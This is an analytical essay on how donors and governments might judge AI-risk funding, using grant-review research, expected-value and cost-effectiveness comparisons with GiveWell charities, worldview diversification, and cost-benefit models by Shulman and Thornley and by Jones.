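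Open Philanthropy held its own contest in 2023 and divided $225,000 among six essays. It awarded the prizes for the quality of the argument, not for any particular change in Open Philanthropy's estimates. One winning essay pointed out that long-term interest rates were low. If investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within 30 years, they would have less reason to save, and rates should be higher.

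Readers noticed that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than Open Philanthropy was, and some worried that the funder was losing interest in the problem. The organisers replied that sceptical winners were to be expected, because they had wanted the best challenges to their views. They added that the winning essays had not collectively changed the judges' views much, and that other employees might have chosen different winners. So the judges read critics' arguments and some critics won money, but the contest probably had little influence on the funder.

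It is hard to tell whether the essays were unpersuasive or the judges were stubborn. Open Philanthropy had already spent years on these questions, so a thoughtful judge could reasonably find nothing decisive in an essay and still think it deserved a prize, but a stubborn judge would do the same. If each judge had published an estimate before and after reading the entries, outsiders could at least have seen which arguments changed those estimates. The Future Fund's version would have made any change public, but it would also have rewarded whatever persuaded the judges, whether or not it was true.

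### Averages or enthusiasts

Decades of research on grant review have found that reviewers often disagree about the same proposal. Cole, Cole and Simon (1981), in *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review*, had new reviewers assess 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already reviewed, and found that whether a proposal won funding depended largely on which reviewers it happened to get. Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, asked 43 reviewers to judge 25 applications for medical research and found no agreement about their quality. All 25 were good enough to win funding eventually, so the study tested whether reviewers could tell good applications from very good ones, not whether they could recognise worthless ones.

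Reviewers' scores do have some predictive value. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, studied more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health and found that projects with better scores later produced more papers and citations. This may not hold for AI risk grants, because nobody can measure their main result.

Random disagreement among reviewers is a good reason to average their scores. If their errors are independent, the average of four scores has half the typical error of one. Relying on the most enthusiastic reviewer instead makes the errors worse. Suppose six reviewers score a project, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. Their average will be right in expectation, but the highest of the six scores will be about 1.3 points too high on average. A funder that backs any project one reviewer loves will therefore fund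 many overrated projects, and adding reviewers will make the problem worse.

But averaging cannot remove a bias that the reviewers share. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau and colleagues (2016) had 142 researchers evaluate 15 medical proposals at a leading university, and the researchers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. Letting reviewers confer may not help. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane and colleagues (2022) showed evaluators other people's scores. The evaluators lowered their own scores more after seeing harsher ones than they raised them after seeing kinder ones. This is a concern for a scored vote in which managers see a colleague's score first, because a critical first score may influence them more than an equally favourable one.

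Averaging judges' scores probably rejects some unusual ideas, and letting one enthusiastic judge approve an idea probably admits some bad ones. How much each matters depends on numbers that no funder has measured, but an invented example can illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose six independent judges consider 10 good unusual ideas and 100 bad ones. Each judge has a 20% chance of loving a given good idea and a 5% chance of loving a given bad one.

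| Judges who must love the idea | Good ideas funded | Bad ideas funded |
|---|---|---|
| One of six | about 7 | about 26 |
| Two of six | about 3 | about 3 |
| Four of six | almost none | almost none |

If one good idea is worth ten ordinary grants and bad ideas do no harm, a funder that can afford 33 grants should fund any idea that has one enthusiastic judge. If money is short, requiring two enthusiastic judges looks much better, because that rule removes nearly nine-tenths of the bad ideas and keeps almost half of the good ones. A majority vote is the worst of these rules for finding unusual work, but it makes more sense for grants that could do serious damage, such as publicity that might set governments against the whole field or research that might speed up dangerous AI.

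Real judges aren't independent, which weakens the case for all of these rules. Tallinn chooses his recommenders partly for their variety, but most of them in 2021 approached giving much as effective altruists do. If five of six judges learned about AI risk from the same books and friends, the second judge to love an idea will often love it for the same mistaken reason as the first. A funder could learn more from a second opinion by asking somebody from a different field or somebody who has opposed its earlier grants.

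Some funders combine the two approaches. The Villum Foundation in Denmark has given each reviewer in one of its science programmes a "golden ticket", which guarantees funding for one proposal whatever the other reviewers think. Because each reviewer has only one ticket, the number of mistakes that enthusiasts can make is limited. An AI risk fund that decides by vote could set aside a tenth of its budget for golden tickets, as long as any manager who expected real harm could still stop the grant.

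The amount of money available also affects how strict a one-enthusiast rule is. In 2021, any one of Tallinn's recommenders would have returned a substantial part of the $9.6 million if given all of it, for lack of good applicants. Together they spent nearly all of it, because each could add projects the others had passed over, and an applicant often needed to persuade only one recommender that a grant was better than nothing. By 2025, Mowshowitz was seeing more strong applicants than the fund could support, so even an enthusiast had to leave some out. If Anthropic's donors bring in money faster than good projects appear, the rule will become lenient again.

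## The case for letting cost-effectiveness decide

A donor can make the same kind of estimates as Tallinn's recommenders for causes outside AI as well, comparing an AI safety group with a malaria charity and giving wherever a dollar is expected to do the most good. Endorsements would then matter only if they changed the estimate. This appeals to donors who distrust reputations, because a famous supporter cannot make up for a poor ratio of benefit to cost.

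### Counting only people alive today

Suppose that $1 billion of AI safety work would lower the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the money would save 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. This version of the argument doesn't depend on any view about future generations.

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* provides the usual comparison. For grants made from 2022 to 2024, it puts the average cost of saving a life at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash payments that encourage parents to vaccinate babies, and $5,500 for bed nets. The AI work in the example is about three to four times as cost-effective.

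That advantage could easily disappear. At $5,000 a life, $1 billion given to GiveWell's charities would save 200,000 people. The AI work would match this if it lowered extinction risk by 0.0025 percentage points, or one chance in 40,000.

| Fall in extinction risk from $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 8 million | $125 |
| 0.01 | 800,000 | $1,250 |
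| 0.0025 (break-even) | 200,000 | $5,000 |
| 0.001 | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.0001 | 8,000 | $125,000 |

A careful donor would adjust the break-even in two ways. GiveWell's charities mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person who would die in an extinction. In 2021 Open Philanthropy counted a young child's death from malaria as a loss of 51 healthy years and an adult's as 32. Treating everyone who would die in an extinction as an adult raises the break-even to about 0.004 percentage points. But new donations pay for GiveWell's next-best programmes, which do less good per dollar than its average one. GiveWell estimates that its 2025 grants did, on average, 16 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, while its minimum was 8 times. If the last dollar does half as much good as the average one, the break-even falls to about 0.002 percentage points.

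These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about AI. The top and bottom rows of the table differ by a factor of 1,000, and nobody can measure which row is right.

The benefit of a grant for AI safety depends on the size of the risk and the share of it that the money removes. If the risk of extinction from AI is 10%, $1 billion breaks even by removing one four-thousandth of it. If the risk is 0.1%, the same money has to remove one fortieth. Somebody who thinks the danger is small can therefore still favour AI safety work if progress is easy, and somebody who thinks it is enormous can favour bed nets if nobody knows how to reduce the risk.

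### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent the birth of everyone who would have lived later. Longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, think this loss is most of what is at stake. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) traces their recent arguments to the "astronomical scale" of the far future. Beckstead, for example, argued that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, and that if so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.

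In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom calculated that if Earth supports a billion people at a time for a billion years, about 10 million billion people (10^16) will live on it. Lowering the risk of losing that future by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 100 million lives. With Bostrom's figure, the risk reduction needed for $1 billion to break even falls from one chance in 40,000 to two chances in 100 billion.

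Jason Matheny applied the argument to an actual budget decision in 2007, in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*. He supposed that spending $20 billion on finding and deflecting asteroids would halve a one in a million chance of extinction this century, and that without extinction Earth would have a population of 10 billion for 1.6 million years. The programme would then save 8 billion years of life in expectation, at $2.50 per year. The method suits asteroids unusually well because astronomers can estimate how often large ones strike, whereas there is no comparable record for AI.

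How much to value future people is a moral question that knowledge of AI doesn't help answer, so a donor can defer to a computer scientist about AI without deferring on this. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* puts the loss from the destruction of the Earth at about 10^17 lives if future generations are counted, ten million times the immediate deaths. Its author would value successors as highly as contemporaries, but asks who is harmed if they are never born. The paper adds that policy on such risks should rest on the majority's view of this question, which may differ from the author's.

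People who reject simply adding up lives may still have to accept the argument. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* shows that many non-additive theories support nearly the same choices as additive ones if enough people and animals exist whom the decision cannot affect. This can be true even of a theory that values average wellbeing, which gives no obvious reason to want a larger future population.

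In practice, counting future generations makes it too easy to justify funding AI safety. Almost any project with some connection to AI, pandemics or nuclear war might lower extinction risk by two chances in 100 billion, so the estimate doesn't help donors tell good projects from bad ones. A project might also raise the risk by the same amount, causing as much harm as the benefit the donor had hoped for.

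Small assumptions can even change whether a programme is judged beneficial or harmful. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a programme that speeds up science by a year and so brings dangerous technologies sooner. It calculates how valuable the distant future would have to be for the danger to outweigh the benefits, rather than choosing a value for that future. Assuming that the programme also lowered existential risk by about 0.26% raised this threshold by about 17%. A donor whose own value for the future lay between the two thresholds would judge the programme harmful without that assumption and beneficial with it.

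### Pascal's mugging

Open Philanthropy later gave a numerical example of Pascal's Mugging, which Karnofsky had complained about in 2012. A stranger asks for five dollars and promises to use magic to help trillions of beings, and the donor is 99.99999% sure that the story is false. A one in ten million chance of helping a trillion beings amounts to helping 100,000 in expectation, far more than five dollars could help elsewhere. A donor who always follows expected value will therefore pay anyone who promises a large enough benefit.

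Defenders of AI safety work usually reply that extinction from AI isn't far-fetched, and that many specialists put its probability at several per cent. But the chance that a donation prevents extinction is much smaller. In the first example, $1 billion had one chance in 10,000 of preventing it, so a $1 million grant has about one in ten million, the same probability as the mugger's promise.

A better reply is that the grant's odds are small because many donors share the work. A thousand such grants together have one chance in 10,000, and a large enough effort might have one in a hundred. Similarly, one ballot almost never decides an election, but a million ballots often do. Paying the mugger a thousand times, however, doesn't make his story any more likely. This reply works as long as the whole effort has a reasonable chance of success, but not if the only support for the probability is that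 nobody can prove it is zero.

Open Philanthropy was not sure that expected value worked even in less extreme cases. It was comfortable using it for a fair coin, but worried that asking oneself for a probability might not work for a question such as when transformative AI will arrive. It still gave at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years.

### Shrinking uncertain estimates

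Karnofsky had offered a more precise answer in a 2011 GiveWell post, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. He argued that a donor should combine any estimate with what the donor already knows about how much good projects usually do. The less reliable the estimate, the less it should move the donor. If both kinds of uncertainty follow bell curves, and the donor expects an average project to do no net good, the calculation is:

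revised estimate = original estimate × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

The prior variance is the square of how far a project's true value typically falls from the average, and the error variance is the square of how far an estimate typically falls from the true value. The table applies the formula to the earlier examples, measured in lives saved per $1 million, and assumes a typical distance of 100 lives between a project's true value and the average.

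| Project | Original estimate | Typical error | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 200 | 50 | 160 |
| AI safety work | 800 | 1,000 | about 8 |
| AI safety work with a claim ten times as large | 8,000 | 10,000 | about 0.8 |

The AI work started out four times as good as the bed nets and ended up 20 times worse. A claim ten times larger is even less persuasive, because the error grows with it. Karnofsky used this result to explain why a sensible donor can ignore Pascal's mugger.

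The formula also shows how much expert opinion could add. Suppose 25 experts independently estimated the value of the AI work, each with a typical error of 1,000, and their estimates averaged 800. The error of the average would be 200, and the revised estimate would rise to 160, the same as for the bed nets. With 100 independent experts, the revised estimate would be 400. But if the experts had all relied on the same few arguments, it would stay close to 8 no matter how many of them signed a letter.

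Critics can fairly object that the bell curve in this example makes a project that truly saved 800 lives per $1 million practically impossible, because it would be eight standard deviations better than average. Some past projects have been far better than average, including the farming research behind the Green Revolution. Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* (2019) looked at five compilations of estimates for health and social programmes. In each, a programme one standard deviation better than the middle was about five to ten times as cost-effective as the middle one, although errors in the estimates probably exaggerated the spread.

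With a distribution like that, a donor can apply the formula to orders of magnitude instead of lives. Suppose a programme one standard deviation above the middle is seven times as good as a typical one, and somebody claims that a project is 1,000 times as good. If the claim could easily be out by a factor of ten, the middle of the revised range is about 18 times as good as a typical project. If it could be out by a factor of 100, the middle is only about three times as good. A bigger claim no longer leads to a lower revised estimate, but most of the apparent advantage still disappears.

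Nobody has measured the error in estimates about AI risk either. A donor who thought the typical error in the table was 100 lives instead of 1,000 would get a revised estimate of 400 and prefer the AI work. Karnofsky's formula can't settle that disagreement, but it puts the burden on anyone making a large claim to explain why the estimate is reliable.

### How long would humanity last?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count and that donors should maximise expected value, but he disputes the arithmetic. If the risk of extinction were 20% in every century, surviving this one would leave humanity facing the same danger in the next. It could then expect only about five more centuries, compared with the 10 million in Bostrom's billion years.

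If the future holds 10^16 lives, as Bostrom estimates, spending $1 billion to lower this century's risk by 0.01 percentage points saves a trillion lives, at a tenth of a cent each. If we instead expect five centuries with 10 billion people living in each, the same reduction saves 5 million lives, at $200 each.

Thorstad's result is awkward for people who believe the risk is very high. In his simple model, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century of human life, whether the risk is 2% or 50%. Removing a tenth of a higher risk makes survival this century more likely by a larger amount, but if the same risk recurs in every century, the future being protected is also shorter in expectation.

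Longtermists can answer that we live in a uniquely dangerous "time of perils", after which the risk of extinction will fall sharply. If it fell to 0.1% a century, humanity could expect to survive for about another thousand centuries. Some think a safe superintelligence would keep the risk low by guarding against later threats. Thorstad finds the arguments for such a lasting fall weak. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so donors who count on one for this protection add a second uncertain forecast to the one about extinction.

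Thorstad also criticises estimates that treat a tiny change in humanity's chance of reaching the distant future as a modest achievement. To have even one chance in 100 million of surviving for a billion years, humanity would have to keep the average risk below about two in a million per century. Reaching and maintaining that level would be extraordinarily difficult. He adds that such estimates often assume the population will stay near the most the planet can support, when it may shrink.

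These objections remove the astronomical numbers, but much of the case remains. At $200 a life, the AI work would still be 25 times as cost-effective as bed nets at $5,000. A sceptic would have to dispute the probability, showing that the 0.01 percentage point figure is at least 25 times too high. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes it by questioning leading arguments that AI threatens human existence, and notes that such doubts may make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive.

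### The funding bar in global health

Coefficient Giving lets cost-effectiveness decide much of its spending on global health. Its unit of benefit is the value of giving one dollar to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. It assumes that a 1% raise benefits everyone equally, so a dollar is worth 100 times as much to somebody who earns $500. It values a year of healthy life at 100,000 of these units. A funding bar of 1,000x therefore means a grant must produce a healthy year for every $100.

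Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* gives the example of a team developing a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. Staff estimated the chances that regulators would validate the scanner, use it and succeed in reducing the lead. Multiplying these together, they expected a 0.16% fall in the world's total harm from lead, or about 23,000 healthy years. The grant cost $350,000, which made it roughly a 6,500x opportunity.

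The bar has moved a good deal:

| When | Bar | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 100x | Equal to giving cash to very poor people |
| 2019 | about 1,000x | GiveWell had found many programmes better than cash |
| 2023 | about 2,100x | Assets had fallen and staff had found better opportunities |
| December 2025 | about 2,000x | Assets had recovered |
| July 2026 | about 1,000x | Staff expected much more money in future |

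The two 1,000x bars differ slightly, because Open Philanthropy doubled the value it places on a healthy year in 2021. For the typical mix of programmes that GiveWell recommends, the new 1,000x was about 20% easier to reach than the old one. The bar also falls when a funder gets richer, so a grant that failed in December 2025 could pass in July 2026 without any new evidence about it.

Open Philanthropy's experience in 2019 bears out Karnofsky's warning about optimistic estimates. It looked at 33 of its larger grants in American policy and scientific research, worth $73 million, for which staff had roughly estimated cost-effectiveness. All 33 cleared 100x, but only eight cleared 1,000x. Even those estimates were probably too high, since the programme officers who made them generally already wanted to recommend the grants.

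More recently, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell estimated the value of a sample of each other's grants. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that they nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, which Coefficient Giving valued 1.11 times as highly on average. For Coefficient Giving's own grants, which include more research and policy work, its estimates were about three times GiveWell's, compared with 1.27 times in a 2022 exercise with different grants.

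Both organisations have years of practice and broadly similar values, and Coefficient Giving grew out of GiveWell. If their estimates can differ threefold for health and economic policy grants, estimates for AI safety could easily differ a hundredfold. GiveWell warned that estimates for speculative work are "highly sensitive to very hard-to-estimate assumptions". Coefficient Giving responded to the disagreement by giving both sets of researchers equal weight when converting between their units.

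### What takes the place of the bar for AI

Open Philanthropy explicitly left the far future out of this system. In 2016 it said that when it couldn't compare a grant with cash transfers, it often used rules of thumb, such as whether the grant would substantially strengthen the community working on the problem. A programme that trains good researchers could pass this test even if nobody had estimated how much their research would reduce the risk.

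Open Philanthropy developed a more systematic method for choosing longtermist grants after November 2022, when the collapse of FTX and a fall in Meta's share price led it to pause most new longtermist commitments. Karnofsky announced the result in January 2023, in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. Staff had ranked past grants by Open Philanthropy and FTX-related funders and sorted them into tiers. They assumed that 30% to 50% of Open Philanthropy's money would go to longtermist causes and calculated the annual spending that would use this up in 20 to 50 years. Then they checked which past grants they could have afforded at different budgets. They used a good deal of intuition in deciding to fund everything in the fourth tier or above, and some grants in the fifth.

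For longtermist grants, staff first assumed a share of the budget and then asked which grants it would cover. This method can show that one AI grant looks better than another, but not that either does more good than bed nets. In global health, comparing benefits helps determine how much each programme gets.

Coefficient Giving has some good reasons not to put both kinds of grant on one scale. Most of the value of an AI grant might come from benefits to future generations, to whom some donors give much less weight. GiveWell deliberately reduces its estimates to account for weak evidence, and a rough guess about AI may not include such reductions. Open Philanthropy said in 2021 that even within global health, it wasn't confident its estimates, or the bar itself, were within a factor of two of the truth. It had earlier listed how to compare small reductions in catastrophic risk with other grants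 as an open research question. In his 2025 letter, Berger wrote that Coefficient Giving tries to equalise the value of an extra dollar within causes and "sometimes across" them.

A funder that declines to compare two causes still has to divide its money between them. Suppose it could give its last $1 million to either bed nets or AI safety, and sees no reason to change its current split. If the bed nets would save 200 lives, the funder is acting as though the AI grant would do about as much good. Counting only people now alive, the grant would have to lower extinction risk by about one in 40 million to do that. A donor deciding whether to trust the funder would learn something from seeing that number, even if the funder says the two kinds of good have no common measure.

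### Worldview diversification

The funder's answer is worldview diversification, which means dividing a budget among several plausible sets of moral and empirical assumptions instead of giving it all to one. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* names four: one focused on measurable improvements in human health and income, one on global catastrophic risks, one on scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. The funder has no precise formula for dividing money among them and generally relies on how credible each seems overall.

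Part of the argument is that each additional dollar does less good as a cause receives more funding. Karnofsky guessed in 2016 that giving ten times as much to a cause like AI risk would do only about twice as much good. He imagined ten worldviews, one of which was five times as good as each of the others. On that assumption, dividing the money equally among all ten would do 14 units of good, while putting it all into the best one would do 10.

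This works only if the worldviews are fairly close in value, as Karnofsky acknowledged. In the first example, AI safety work was four times as good as bed nets. If returns kept falling at the rate he guessed, increasing spending on AI safety about sevenfold would remove that advantage, so a large funder should soon divide its money. With Bostrom's figure for the future population, AI safety work was 5 million times as good, and spending on it would have to grow almost 4-billion-fold before bed nets were as good a use of money. A donor who believes the second calculation can't use diminishing returns to justify funding bed nets.

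Coefficient Giving now puts more weight on the claim, which it concedes is controversial, that people with different values may have no common scale for comparing causes. Karnofsky also imagined people with different values making an agreement before they knew which of them would be rich. They might well agree that whoever became very rich should pay for some of everyone's causes. By his rough numbers, keeping the agreement would mean that person gave up about half the good they could otherwise have done by their own standards, but everyone in the agreement would gain a great deal if somebody else became rich.

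Funding work on vaccines or farm animals also helps a funder learn whether it is good at giving money away, because people can check the results. A funder that worked only on extinction risks might never find out. The benefit is limited, though, because a funder that is excellent at choosing vaccination programmes may still be poor at choosing AI researchers.

Karnofsky didn't recommend diversification to every donor. A donor giving $100,000 a year won't exhaust the good opportunities in any cause, and a donor who is highly confident in one cause has little reason to fund the others. The new donors from Anthropic will differ in how much they give and how confident they are in one cause, so they shouldn't simply copy Coefficient Giving's division of money among causes.

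### The billion dollars for GiveWell

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. Outsiders expect it to give about as much for AI risk in 2026. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell expects its total grants to approach or exceed $1 billion this year, up from $418 million in 2025. GiveWell has also lowered its funding threshold from 8 times its benchmark to 6, which may allow around $90 million in grants it would otherwise have turned down.

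The calculation behind the size of the gift compared GiveWell's programmes with Coefficient Giving's other work on global health and wellbeing, not with AI, so the commitment doesn't mean that Coefficient Giving has decided bed nets are as good as AI safety. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls the commitment a one-off surge. Staff chose to give more now mainly because they expect much more money for global health in future, from Good Ventures and other donors. They want to fund the best programmes before that money arrives and help organisations grow enough to use it.

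Beliefs about AI still affected the decision. Coefficient Giving thinks that transformative AI, if managed safely, could make the world so much richer that it needs less health aid, which is a reason to spend on health sooner. It is also a reason to spend more on AI safety, which the organization says it is still expanding rapidly. A higher estimate of how fast AI will progress can therefore raise both budgets.

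Some effective altruists thought the money would do more good elsewhere. Dalva argued in an online discussion that work in AI, biosecurity and several other fields would likely have a much higher return over ten years. Someone pointed out in reply that Coefficient Giving has far more to give than this $1 billion, so the gift may not have come at the expense of those fields. That is probably right for 2026, because staff time is the main limit on its AI grants, and GiveWell's staff choose the health grants.

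It may not be right for later years. Money that Good Ventures spends on nets in 2026 will not be available for AI safety in 2030, and the expected new wealth may not replace it. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) says this new funding is as likely to be much larger than expected as it is to be low or zero. If it is close to zero, Dalva's objection will look much stronger.

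Coefficient Giving's largest announced grant is also for bed nets. In August, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell committed $276 million to net campaigns in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, $212 million of it from Coefficient Giving. At GiveWell's average of $5,500 per life saved, the $276 million would save about 50,000 people. To match that rate, Resolution's $160 million would have to lower extinction risk by about one chance in 275,000, counting only people now alive.

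### Where the probabilities come from

Cost-effectiveness estimates in global health also depend on expert judgement, but many of the important numbers come from experiments. For example, GiveWell recommends a programme that gives an antibiotic to infants in Burkina Faso, and a large randomised trial found that mass treatment with the drug reduced child mortality by roughly 14%. Analysts can start from that measurement when they argue about whether the result will hold in another country.

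For AI risk, experts have to supply numbers at every stage. The 0.01 percentage points in the first example might come from three guesses:

- The chance of extinction from AI is 10%.
- The proposed approach, if carried out well, would remove 1% of that risk.
- The organisations that received the money would have a 10% chance of carrying it out well.

Multiplied together, the three guesses give one chance in 10,000. The first is about the problem, the second the approach and the third the grantees. If each could be three times too high or too low, the true cost of saving a life could be between about $46 and $34,000, a range that easily includes the figure for bed nets.

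A donor who asks only for evidence that the problem is real therefore learns less than it seems. Suppose several eminent scientists persuade the donor to raise the probability that it is real from 10% to 20%. Their opinion is useful, since it doubles the estimate of cost-effectiveness. But if a specialist then persuades the donor that the approach would remove 0.01% of the risk instead of 1%, the estimate falls a hundredfold. Surveys of researchers mostly cover the probability that the problem is real, and hardly anybody collects opinions on how much of the risk an approach would remove.

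The same people may also influence all three numbers. If an adviser believes that AI is extremely dangerous, has spent years on one approach and knows the applicants well, their three guesses will probably err in the same direction. The resulting estimate looks more rigorous than a letter of support, but it may count the same opinion three times. A funder could ask different people for each number and include at least one specialist who has left the approach for another.

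Experts often refuse to estimate probabilities as small as these calculations need. A funder can make the task easier by first working out how much a grant would have to reduce the risk. To match bed nets that save a life for every $5,000, the initial $10 million for Tsimerman's institute has to lower extinction risk by one chance in 4 million. If the risk from AI is 10%, the institute must remove 1/400,000 of that risk. A mathematician can say what the visiting professors would have to discover, how likely they are to discover it in a semester, and whether an AI company would use the result, even if they can't verify that figure.

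## What cost-benefit analysis says governments should spend

Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on small reductions in the risk of death. When a US agency considers a rule on car brakes or drinking water, it estimates how many deaths the rule would prevent, puts a dollar value on preventing them and compares the total with the rule's cost. Several economists and philosophers have applied this method to AI risk and concluded that governments should spend far more than they do, in one case almost a sixth of national income.

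### The price of a small risk

Economists value preventing one death at the total amount a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. They call this amount the value of a statistical life, and it is different from what a person would pay to avoid certain death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

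Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, but US agencies rely mainly on wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than similar safe ones, and the difference shows how much workers want for taking the extra risk. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of preventing one death was $11.8 million in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

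Agencies also discount future benefits. At 7% a year, a dollar of benefit in ten years counts as about 51 cents today, and at 3%, about 74 cents. They usually count only benefits to their own country's people, and they exclude lives that might begin centuries from now.

Under these rules, at $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $10 million × 1% = $100,000 per person, or $33 trillion for all 330 million Americans. The amount per person is more than the average American's annual income of about $85,000 because avoiding the risk protects all the years a person has left.

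That figure is probably too high, because a worker who wants $1,000 to accept a one in 10,000 risk may not have $100,000 to spend on avoiding a risk a hundred times larger. The method is more reliable for a programme that lowers the risk slightly. Before discounting, a $1 billion programme is worth it to the United States if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by about one in 3.3 million. A donor comparing the same programme with bed nets would need it to lower that chance by one in 40,000. The reduction the government needs is about 80 times smaller, even though it leaves out the 96% of the world's people who live elsewhere, because it will pay 2,000 times as much as the donor to save a life. AI safety work could therefore be a good use of tax money but a poor use of charitable donations.

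### Shulman and Thornley's package

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more spending on catastrophe prevention. They think democratic governments can't base policy on the future lives that extinction would prevent. A government that gave those lives full weight would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it from office.

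Their estimate of the danger comes mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics. He has separately put the risk of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Together these give about a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. If 5 billion of up to 9 billion people died, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe this decade would be about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

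The package they propose for the United States includes vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
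2. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the package's benefits exceed its cost even without counting people born later. Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose cautious numbers. They think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, the $11.8 million value and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, 20 times the cost.

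The result also depends on the dollar value placed on a year of healthy life. Analysts in the United States often judge medical treatments against a threshold of $50,000 per year, which would put the package's benefit at only about $206 billion, roughly half its cost. Shulman and Thornley reply that this threshold has no principled basis and that nobody has updated it for inflation since the 1990s. At $100,000 per year, the benefit would slightly exceed the cost.

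The package is also a weaker argument for AI spending than it looks, because AI is a small part of it. Of the $320 billion itemised, up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance and about $300 billion is for protection against pandemics. The pandemic measures have a separate justification. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the annual chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures' annual cost. There is no such record of AI disasters, and the package could pass a cost-benefit test even if its AI part achieved nothing.

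The AI spending looks worthwhile on its own, though. On the cautious assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of catastrophe this decade by one chance in 65,000. If AI poses a 1% risk over the decade, roughly what Ord's figure implies, the programme would have to cut that risk by one part in 650. If the risk is ten times smaller, it would have to cut it by one part in 65, which still seems a modest target for a programme of that size.

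### Jones's model

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked a more ambitious question: what share of its income should a country spend on this? In the model of Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a fixed period. At the end of the period, either AI kills everyone or the danger has passed. The main variables have these baseline values:

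- The chance of extinction if nobody spends anything on safety is 1%.
- Money can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The rest of an average person's life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption.
- The period lasts ten years.

Future generations count for nothing. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar of consumption. Jones writes this condition as:

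s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Jones gets a rough answer by multiplying three numbers: the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1% (0.01), the risk that remains (1%), and the value of future life divided by current consumption (180). The result suggests spending about 1.8% of GDP. But the first two numbers change as spending rises. When he solves the full model, the best level is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

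The best level of spending can fall if spending is either less or more effective than the baseline assumes. If spending a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk, instead of half, the best level falls to 7.2%. If it would remove 80%, the best level falls to 12.5%, because less money is enough. If spending is five times less effective than in the baseline, the best level is zero.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in 33.1%. He drew the risk evenly from between 0% and 2%, so only one run in 20 had a risk below 0.1%. Someone who thinks such low risks are more likely than that would get zero more often.

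The baseline result is hard to reconcile with Jones's own starting point, that removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000 a person. Paying that amount over ten years would take about 12% of income a year. The model's optimal spending is higher, at 15.8% a year, and removes only a third of the risk. The average American would give up about $134,000 over the decade for a benefit worth about $33,000.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption, which overstates the value of life relative to spending by a factor of ten. With both measured in decades, the best level of spending at the baseline values is zero, and the 8.1% average would fall too. In January 2026, Jones was still giving an average of slightly more than 8%, according to an article for Stanford's business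 school (Gilson 2026).

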